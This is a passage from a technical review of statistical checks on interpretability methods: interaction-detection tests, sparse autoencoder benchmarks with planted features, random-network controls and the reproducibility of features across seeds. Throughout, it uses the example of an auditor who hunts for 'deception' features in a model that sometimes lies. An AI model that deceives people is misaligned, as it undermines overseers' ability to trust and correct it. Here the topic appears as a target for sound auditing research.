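Another problem is that the intervals cover a score for the particular models trained, which can differ from zero even when the process that generated the data has no such interaction. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) ran the data-splitting version on artificial data with 50 features and three real interactions. After a correction for testing all 1,225 pairs, it returned 399 pairs on average. This can happen even when the intervals are valid, because four separately trained models differ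 a little even when the removed features are irrelevant. Their score is therefore rarely exactly zero, and a large test set will detect the difference.

Gao and Sun's own method, LENS, starts from a different definition. They call an interaction real if it appears again, and is large enough to matter, when the same algorithm trains a second model on separate data. LENS divides the data into three parts and trains one model on each of the first two. For every pair of features, it sets both to each combination of values on a grid and averages the first model's predictions over real rows. It then subtracts the separate effects of the two features, which leaves a table $r_D$ containing only the interaction. It does the same with the second model and the third part of the data to get $r_C$. The replication ratio

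$$\theta = \frac{\langle r_D, r_C \rangle}{\lVert r_D \rVert^2}$$

is 1 if the second model reproduces the pattern exactly and 0 if it has nothing of it. Errors that only one model makes cancel on average.

Gao and Sun used LENS on 678,013 French car insurance policies. In the first of five random splits, the strongest interaction was between a car's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between age and region was the fifth strongest, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Each model had learned a regional adjustment for new cars based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars per region, and the two models' adjustments disagreed. When each model had only 20,000 policies, an average of only two of the seven strongest interactions passed LENS.

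Two models trained by the same algorithm can make the same mistake, so replication alone does not show that an interaction is real. For example, if the true function is a sum of two effects, but a small decision tree always splits on the second feature only where the first is high, the tree will contain an interaction whichever sample it is trained on. LENS therefore also requires the reproduced strength to exceed a floor of 2% of the spread of the model's predictions. Without this floor, an average of 403 out of 1,225 pairs passed in neural networks trained on data with no interactions. With it, LENS found exactly the three real interactions in 19 of 20 runs on the data where iLOCO had returned 399. On ten benchmark functions, LENS returned no false pairs and found 91% of the interactions above the floor, compared with 45% for a method based on knockoffs.

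LENS corrects for testing all pairs and limits the false discovery rate, where a discovery is false if the second model doesn't reproduce enough of the pattern. The limit holds for the two trained models at hand as the number of test rows grows. The list of interactions depends largely on the floor, the minimum size the analyst requires of an interaction. In the simulations, raising the floor from 2% to 5% cut the share of interactions found from 91% to 64%, while changing the significance level from 1% to 20% altered none of the lists.

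The interactions LENS reports also depend on the learning algorithm. When Gao and Sun added near-copies of two interacting features, LENS with boosted trees reported the real pair along with two false pairs involving copies in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it reported only the real pair in 56 of 60 runs. Both results fit the definition, since the trees learn the false pairs again on new data. Gao and Sun did not test whether training with two different algorithms would remove such pairs. It might, but it could also remove real interactions that only one algorithm can represent.

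Requiring a second model to confirm each interaction doesn't make the list of interactions stable. On two credit datasets with only weak interactions, LENS kept averages of 2 and 5 of the 253 pairs. The overlap between lists from different random splits was 0.05 for one dataset and 0.21 for the other.

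## Experiments with known features and with random controls

Gao and Sun could count LENS's mistakes on artificial data because they had planted the three real interactions themselves. The same design works for SAEs. A researcher invents a dictionary, generates activations from it, trains an SAE on the activations alone, and compares the learned directions with those in the dictionary. She can also run her analysis where there should be nothing to find, for example on an untrained network. If the results look just as good there, they are weak evidence about the trained network.

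### 3,200 planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features, and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. They scored each true feature by its highest cosine similarity with any learned direction.

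The experiments compared TopK with three other SAE designs. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so some inputs get more features than others. JumpReLU learns a cut-off for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of its dictionary, which pushes common, general features to the front.

When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about 3 inputs per million. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

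Explained variance is a poor guide here, as a rough calculation shows. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically accounts for about 12% of any vector's squared length. A greedy search that picks 20 such directions one after another would leave about $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, unexplained, even if the directions had nothing to do with how the vector was made. An SAE's one-step encoder is cruder than a greedy search, but a wrong dictionary can clearly explain 71% of the variance.

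The recovery percentages are higher if we count occurrences instead of features, because the SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. With the planted frequencies, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% make up about 99%. So TopK probably found nearly all the features that occur often. But every design missed the rare features, which an auditor would need if her model seldom deceives anyone.

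Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is a little surprising, because the true number varies between inputs, and BatchTopK can follow that variation while TopK can't.

### A larger and more structured test

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with more of the structure that researchers expect in language. The most common features are present in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about one in 2,000. The program draws a normal random number for each feature, with correlations between the numbers, and switches on the features whose number exceeds a cut-off. It then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which are arranged in 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its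 parent, "dog", is present, and at most one child of each parent can be present at a time. On average, 34 features are present in a sample.

The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect an SAE for a real language model to be smaller than the true dictionary too. To score the directions, they pair each learned direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_{m(j)}$, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as large as possible, and take the average:

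$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j=1}^{4096} \left| w_j^\top d_{m(j)} \right| .$$

Since each true feature can be used only once, an SAE gets no extra credit for learning the same feature several times.

A separate score, F1, tests the encoder by treating each learned feature as a detector for the closest true feature. Precision $p$ is the share of the learned feature's activations in which the true feature is present, recall $r$ is the share of the true feature's occurrences in which the learned feature activates, and F1 is $2pr/(p+r)$.

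Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 15 to 45 active features and five seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, but their F1 peaked at about 0.88. More active features raised recall and lowered precision for every design. Classifiers trained with labels, which the SAEs did not have, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly.

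The matching pursuit SAE, which picks its features by greedy search, reconstructed its inputs best but recovered the known features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well, while the other designs explained less variance. This agrees with the rough calculation above, since wrong directions fit more easily when there are fewer dimensions. It may also help explain why the five-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues had the lowest error on Pythia-160M but the least agreement between runs.

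### How realistic are planted features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement. They argue that an SAE that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model, where some concepts may not be directions. Korznikov and colleagues also expect more realistic data to make recovery harder.

This is plausible but not certain. A trained network doesn't have to place its features at random. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues arranged theirs in opposite pairs and pentagons, and in a larger network, features that often occur together might have directions that interfere less. Korznikov and colleagues also made their activations unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions. By Wainwright's count, noisy recovery would need about 344 dimensions in their case, and they had 100. SynthSAEBench would need about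 695 and has 768. TopK still learned nearly all the directions in the crowded case, so a dictionary can be learnable even where this theory predicts that finding the right active set for each input will fail.

The dictionary in SynthSAEBench is small, and an SAE with too few features can often reduce its error by mixing several true features into one. The best-fitting dictionary therefore might not contain the true directions at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and say that recovering clean features with a small dictionary is the problem to solve. But an imperfect score then partly reflects the SAE's size and training objective.

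The two groups also disagree about which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench data, TopK did best, with an average best cosine of 0.64 at 20 active features, and Matryoshka did worst, with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka first, ahead of BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The groups used different training settings and slightly different scores, but it is still worrying that the order can reverse on data with known answers.

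The benchmark reproduces several patterns from real language models, which is the best evidence that it is realistic. For example, Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well despite poor reconstruction, and classifiers trained with labels beat SAEs. This supports using the benchmark to compare SAE designs, but we can't use it to estimate what share of a real SAE's features are correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody knows the right settings for the artificial data.

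### Which standard scores follow true recovery

Researchers usually judge SAEs by indirect scores, many of them collected in the SAEBench test suite. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested some of these scores on data with planted features. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and checked whether the SAEs that recovered the planted features better also scored better.

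Sparse probing did reasonably well. It picks the one or few features that best predict a concept, such as a person's profession, and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only those. For planted concepts that the SAEs could be expected to represent at least partly, its rank correlation with MCC was between 0.48 and 0.87. It followed F1 less closely, because the classifier's own cut-off can exclude weak false activations. It also barely distinguishes between SAEs when accuracy is close to 100%. With 16 features per classifier, almost every SAE detected single planted features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

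Two other scores did badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most important for recognising one class and checks whether recognition of the other classes suffers less. At the standard setting of ten removed features, its correlation with MCC was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal deletes features linked to a misleading cue and measures how much less biased a classifier becomes. Its correlation with MCC was 0.65 with ten features removed but −0.64 with 500. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and activations, and it scored lower on spurious correlation removal at the standard setting than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when 500 features were removed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both scores.

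Even the better scores are poor at detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several others, including sparse probing with one feature, a different version scored best with each seed.

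Planted features can't validate two of the most popular scores, because both scores require real language and artificial activations don't contain any. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. RAVEL tests whether editing features changes one fact in a model's output without changing others. The main check on both scores is therefore a random control.

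### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three such controls for SAEs trained on real activations. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, what each feature responds to stays random, and only the cut-offs and the decoder learn. The soft-frozen version lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at least 0.8. They chose this limit after noticing that an ordinary SAE reaches most of its final accuracy early in training, while its directions are still close to where they started.

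The table gives results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, 160 of them active. Sparse probing here uses a single feature, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing is the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
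| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' controls come close to trained SAEs, but the conclusion that they match them is somewhat overstated. The reported scores are 0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, but no single control achieves all three. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which is much worse at causal editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at sparse probing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

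These controls are also less random than they sound, because part of each SAE still learns. Sparse probing uses only the activations of features, which come from the encoder, so the frozen-decoder version takes this test with a fully trained encoder. The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal too. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction is below $10^{-300}$. But suppose $w$ is a starting direction and $f$ a true feature perpendicular to it. The direction

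$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen SAE could therefore contain a recognisable, if diluted, version of every feature a normal SAE finds.

Raising the limit to 0.95 allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 with such a feature. The causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, still close to the trained SAE's 0.72, so a rough version of the right direction seems to be enough to do well on the editing test.

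The causal editing score has a high floor as well. For example, to make a model say that Paris is in Japan, the test transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score averages success at changing the country with success at leaving other facts alone, such as the language people speak in Paris. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama-3-8B trained so badly that it explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. On Llama-3-8B, a tie between a trained SAE and a control therefore means very little, because neither is much better than doing nothing.

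The frozen encoder is the cleanest control for claims about what features detect. Its sparse probing score of 0.64 is about 60% of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of random features, some will happen to follow any given concept. Unlike the false discoveries in earlier sections, a random direction can predict a concept in new texts. The auditor's five deception features could therefore pass a held-out test even if a frozen-encoder SAE would have supplied five others that were nearly as good. She could check this by repeating her ranking with such an SAE and comparing the held-out results.

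The frozen encoder did less well on interpretability. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's features averaged 0.90. Features from the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder, in which the encoder is free to learn, averaged 0.88.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs". That seems right. If an SAE with random parts gets a good score, the score alone can't show that a trained SAE learned those parts. The trained SAE may still have learned the right features, but showing that requires other evidence.

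### Networks that have learned nothing

A more drastic control randomises the network rather than the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each model. The first version was the model before training. The second had all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same average and spread. The third kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) but randomised everything else.

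A language model described 100 features from each SAE and then used the descriptions to recognise where the features were active. In many settings the scores for randomised and trained networks were similar, especially for the larger models. In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. The scores therefore seem to depend heavily on each token having a consistent vector, which even an untrained network provides.

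Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an untrained network might look interpretable. Words already have a sparse structure, and random layers may preserve it. If the input is $x = Dz$ with sparse $z$, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z ,$$

which has the same sparse weights with a new dictionary. Random layers may also create sparse structure themselves. In tests with small random networks, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with few active features almost regardless of whether the inputs were sparse. Heap and colleagues don't know which effect matters more in a transformer.

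The features were not the same in the two kinds of network, though. For each one, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised networks it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

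This fits the main reply from people who use SAEs. A forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, summarises responses from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought the scoring method partly explained them. A description like "active on the word 'nature'" is correct and makes it easy to predict when the feature is active, so a dictionary of single-word features will score well. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find anything more in trained networks.

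Earlier experiments with random controls gave results more favorable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues report that interpretability scores separated trained from random networks in a study of one-layer transformers, and that SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. They point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, whereas most words are rare and have their own meaning. Random layers can therefore pass on ready-made "concepts" from text but not from chess.

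An SAE trained on an untrained network can have a feature for "nature" because the activations contain that information, so the feature doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Similarly, the auditor could mistake a feature that merely responds to words such as "secretly" for a "deception" feature. To check, she can train an SAE on an untrained version of her model. If some of its features separate the same transcripts equally well, the separation probably comes from the words.

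### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this kind of control a general rule. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives an equivalent example for language models, in which some directions in a BERT model with random weights correlate significantly with the sentiment of film reviews.

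A correction for multiple tests would remove that particular result. But a classifier trained on the random network's activations also predicts sentiment better than chance, and no such correction will remove a real effect. The paper therefore proposes to treat an explanation as an estimate and to test it against what the same method finds in other networks. If $T$ measures how good the explanation is and the researcher repeats the analysis on $B$ randomised networks, the p-value is

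$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1} .$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

Three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks, show how much a random control can change the conclusion. At every layer of a trained BERT, a classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but at no layer was it significantly better than in the randomised networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks. The third experiment used Pythia-160M's representations of place names to predict latitude and longitude. The trained word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the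 trained layers do add some geographical information.

BERT may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. Random layers can preserve the difference between "wonderful" and "awful", which is often enough to classify a review. The test measures what training adds beyond the information in the words, and the result depends on the choice of score $T$. Many of Heap and colleagues' trained networks would probably fail with average interpretability as $T$, but the later layers might well pass with token entropy.

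Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers add anything. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the features and labels are related. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations, which takes much less computation than using new networks. This control wouldn't work for an SAE retrained on the rotated activations, because the SAE could learn rotated versions of the same directions and fit equally well.

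The paper describes tests against random networks as a low bar and exempts exploratory work from them, since its purpose is to suggest hypotheses. It treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem. In its simplest example, two units each copy the input, and the output is on if at least one of them is. As with the paired features of Guo and colleagues, ordinary outputs can't show which unit the network uses, and an explanation based on either would easily beat a random network. Here even removing one unit doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to turn it on. A researcher has to switch each unit on while the input is off to discover that the network uses both.

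## Repeating the selection with new seeds and new samples

Running a method on a random network shows what it produces when there is nothing to find. A researcher can also test whether a particular shortlist depends on luck by repeating the selection on the real network, with part of the data or a new random seed, and checking which items are selected again. Statisticians use a formal version of this procedure, with an error bound, to choose variables.

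### Keeping what most subsamples select

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection method such as the lasso on many random halves of the data and keep the variables that it selects from at least a share $\tau$ of them. About 100 halves is usual. Suppose the method selects $q$ of $p$ candidates from each half on average. Under two assumptions, the expected number of false variables among those kept is at most

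$$\frac{q^2}{(2\tau-1)\,p} .$$

With 1,000 candidates, 50 selections per half and a threshold of 90%, that is about 3.

The bound is easiest to derive if the halves are drawn in pairs with no observations in common, as in *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011). The method selects a given false variable from one half with a probability of at most $q/p$, or 5%, and so from both halves of a pair with a probability of at most 0.25%. If it selects a variable from 90% of all halves, it must select that variable from both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. Since a false variable is selected from both halves in at most 0.25% of pairs on average, its chance of reaching 80% is at most 0.25/80, or about 0.3%. Across 1,000 candidates, that gives an average of at most about three false variables.

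The figure of $q/p$ assumes that the selection method does no worse than random guessing and that the false variables are exchangeable, so that the method is as likely to select one as any other. SAE features don't satisfy the second assumption, because the method will select a false feature far more often if it frequently occurs together with a real one.

Shah and Samworth's bound needs neither assumption, but it limits a different quantity, the number of kept variables that the method had a low probability of selecting, whether they are true or false. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) describes this as a drawback. Shah and Samworth reply, in effect, that resampling can only reveal what the method tends to select. If the method systematically selects a false variable, as the lasso did in the earlier example without noise, the procedure will keep it.

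Meinshausen and Bühlmann partly address this with the randomised lasso, which multiplies each variable's penalty by a new random number in every run. They prove that it can find the right variables where the ordinary lasso can't. In the noiseless example, with multipliers spread evenly between 1 and 2 and a small $\lambda$, the false concept drops out of about 23% of runs and the true ones never do, so keeping only concepts that appear in at least 90% of runs removes the false one. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) instead adds random noise to the predictors, with the same goal of excluding irrelevant variables that correlate with relevant ones.

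Near-synonyms cause the opposite problem. If half of the runs select "sofa" and the other half select "couch", neither word reaches 90%, even though every run selected one of them. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that the procedure depends on how well it ranks the features. Here, the procedure would rank both words below a less relevant concept that has no synonym. Counting the pair as selected whenever a run selects either word would fix this.

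For the auditor, who ranks 32,768 features by z-score and takes the top thirty, the bound at a 90% threshold is 0.03 false features. But to make the top thirty in 90% of the halves, a feature needs a z-score of about 5.7, computed on all 400 transcripts, which is stricter than the Bonferroni cut-off of 4.8. At a 60% threshold, the required z-score falls to about 4.7 and the bound rises to 0.14. Stability selection therefore adds little to her simple ranking. It is more useful for procedures that don't produce p-values, such as a lasso with a tuned penalty.

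### How many features return under a new seed

SAE reruns are harder to compare, because each run learns a new dictionary. A researcher has to decide which features in two dictionaries are the same before counting how often a feature reappears.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two SAEs one to one, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair learned directions with true ones. They paired them once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

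Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature in one SAE as matched in another if the other had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same cosine rule with three seeds and called a feature stable only if both other runs had a match.

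| Study | Activations | Dictionary size | Rule for a match | Features found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 12,288 | decoder, in both other runs | 67% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder | 75% on average |

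(The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output.)

The second and third rows use the same language model, so the model can't explain the difference between them. Dictionary size probably explains part of it, because the overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary and kept everything else the same. Their stricter rule must also lower the figures, since it requires the encoders to agree too. Pairing features one to one hardly matters. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same matches when they took each feature's nearest neighbour instead, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The type of layer may also matter, but nobody has applied both rules to one set of SAEs, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

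The number of active features has a large effect on how many features are stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, the share of features that returned in at least 95% of runs fell from 62% with 32 active features to 50% with 80. In Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. The layer had 512 dimensions, the minimum for the spark condition to hold with 256 active features. More than two-thirds of the features in that last SAE were also dead (never active), but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

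A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two directions "the same", since they are about 45 degrees apart and each accounts for only half of the other's squared length. It is still far above chance, because among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with it.

If each of the auditor's five features had an independent 75% chance of returning, all five would return in 24% of reruns. With a 30% chance each, all five would return in 0.2%. But the averages are a poor guide to particular features. In the GPT-2 study, 52% of features returned in at least 95% of runs and 10% in at most 5%, with relatively few near the middle. The auditor therefore needs to rerun the training and check whether her own five features return. Even if a feature returns in all of ten reruns, its true rate of return could, at 95% confidence,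 be as low as 74%. If it returns in both of only two reruns, the rate could be as low as 22%.

Even with more training, some features almost never return. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of such features levelled off at about 8%. Adding seeds is also a slow way to find all the features. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

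In all three studies, every run saw the same text in the same order, so the figures measure only the effect of the random starting point. Lim and colleagues expect a shared order to make dictionaries easier to match. An auditor who reran the whole study with a new sample of text might recover fewer of her original features.

### What the unstable features are like

An unstable feature can still look meaningful. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87, but its closest match in the second SAE was a nearly unrelated feature that responded to short pieces of words. Stable features had better descriptions on average, but a good description is only weak evidence that a feature will reappear.

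Gerasimov and colleagues measured what stable and unstable features contribute by removing random sets of each. They removed four times as many unstable features because these are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features). Removing the unstable features made the SAE's reconstruction only slightly worse and barely changed the model's next-word predictions. Removing the smaller number of stable features did much more damage. The unstable features also tended to respond to the form of words rather than their meaning. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

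These results are averages over ordinary text. A feature that is active only when the model lies would hardly affect them, even if the model depends on it completely in those cases. So the auditor can't dismiss an unstable feature on this evidence.

Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but some of the remaining features still had descriptions with high scores. A feature that recurs in most runs is therefore evidence of structure the network learned in training.

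Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features are not just noise. They summarised the unstable features of one run by the few directions that best account for them, and these directions accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well. The runs therefore seem to find the same region but divide it up differently, as two SAEs could divide up the circle for the time of day in different ways.

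However, the region is very large. By their measure, the unstable features use 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. A random direction has about 60% of its squared length in a region that size, so this is a much weaker finding than two runs agreeing on one plane.

They also built a small artificial example in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs found the 80 features in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The example shows that a shared plane can make features unstable. However, it doesn't fully support the explanation that runs merely divide the plane differently. If each run had learned 20 random directions in the plane, one of them would almost always lie within 45 degrees of any given direction, so nearly every feature would have reappeared by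 the 0.7 rule. Either the SAEs learned few features in the plane, or the features also pointed partly out of it.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability within one dictionary. The best was crowding, a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features returned more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because every run would have to find the isolated features, while a crowded region would leave room for alternatives. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one is more crowded 82% of the time. Comparing how often the two features are active identifies the stable one only 61% of the time, and combining six measurements identifies it 87% of the time.

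The matches found for crowded features appear to be real rather than accidents of having more neighbours. Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation between a stable feature's activations and those of its match was 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest for the most crowded features. This result covers only features that returned, so it is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' account of those that didn't.

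The reason for the pattern is unknown. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts to which every run devotes many features. An auditor can use crowding to decide which features to check first, but it can't replace the reruns, since roughly one in five such comparisons comes out wrong. Applying the combined predictor to another model also requires care. A version fitted on Pythia-70M did worse than chance on GPT-2 until Lim and colleagues rescaled its inputs.

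### What it costs to make runs agree

The simplest way to get more stable features is to choose another type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs with about 60 active features on GPT-2 and found that 81% of features returned in nearly every run with the lasso's penalty, compared with 52% for TopK. But the SAE with the lasso's penalty explained only 83% of the variance, while TopK explained 89%. JumpReLU was a better compromise, with 62% of features returning and 88% of the variance explained. Paulo and Belrose also found the lasso's penalty more stable than TopK, but Song and colleagues reported the opposite in *Position*. Differences in the number of dead features may explain part of the disagreement.

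Archetypal SAEs (Fel and colleagues, 2025) restrict the dictionary instead. A clustering algorithm finds typical activations, and each direction must be a weighted average of these, with a small deviation allowed. Fel and colleagues reported much better agreement between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this to the shared start mentioned earlier. Every run used the same clusters as its initial dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

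They tested this by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting dictionary. The table shows the average distance between matched directions (one minus the cosine), then the share of variance explained.

| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random starts | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.20, 0.94 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.24, 0.54 | 0.17, 0.76 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.07, 0.57 | 0.11, 0.91 |

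The shared start accounts for all the gain in agreement, and the archetypal restriction reduces agreement. When the archetypal SAEs began from different dictionaries, they moved closer together during training, but only to a distance of 0.35, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. These experiments used one layer of a small language model and one class of pictures (rabbits), with no search for better settings. Archetypal SAEs might therefore do better elsewhere, but the original comparison can't show that they do.

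A shared seed can also affect the results of studies that aren't about stability. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Another group had reported good matches between the features of neighbouring layers in that collection, and the shared seed may explain part of this agreement.

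Brzozowski and Chung found a second source of false agreement. Activations often have a large average, so all the clusters lie in roughly the same direction from zero. In Pythia-160M, the average cosine between different clusters was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation. Without that subtraction, dictionaries can look similar because they share the average, even if they differ in every other way.

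The same two researchers propose their own remedy in Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*. In an ordinary SAE, nothing forces the encoder direction $w_j$ of a feature to agree with its decoder direction $d_j$. Aligned training requires

$$w_j^\top d_j = 1 \quad \text{for every feature } j .$$

In an aligned SAE, if an activation consists only of feature $j$ with strength $t$, the encoder's score for that feature is $t$ plus the constant that the SAE adds to each score. With 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, aligned SAEs agreed more closely across seeds throughout training than unaligned ones. They also had almost no dead features and generally reconstructed activations better, so alignment has no obvious drawback. Part of the gain in agreement may come from the lack of dead features, because a feature that stops learning early stays near its random starting direction. The method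 has so far been tested on only two language models, neither of them large.

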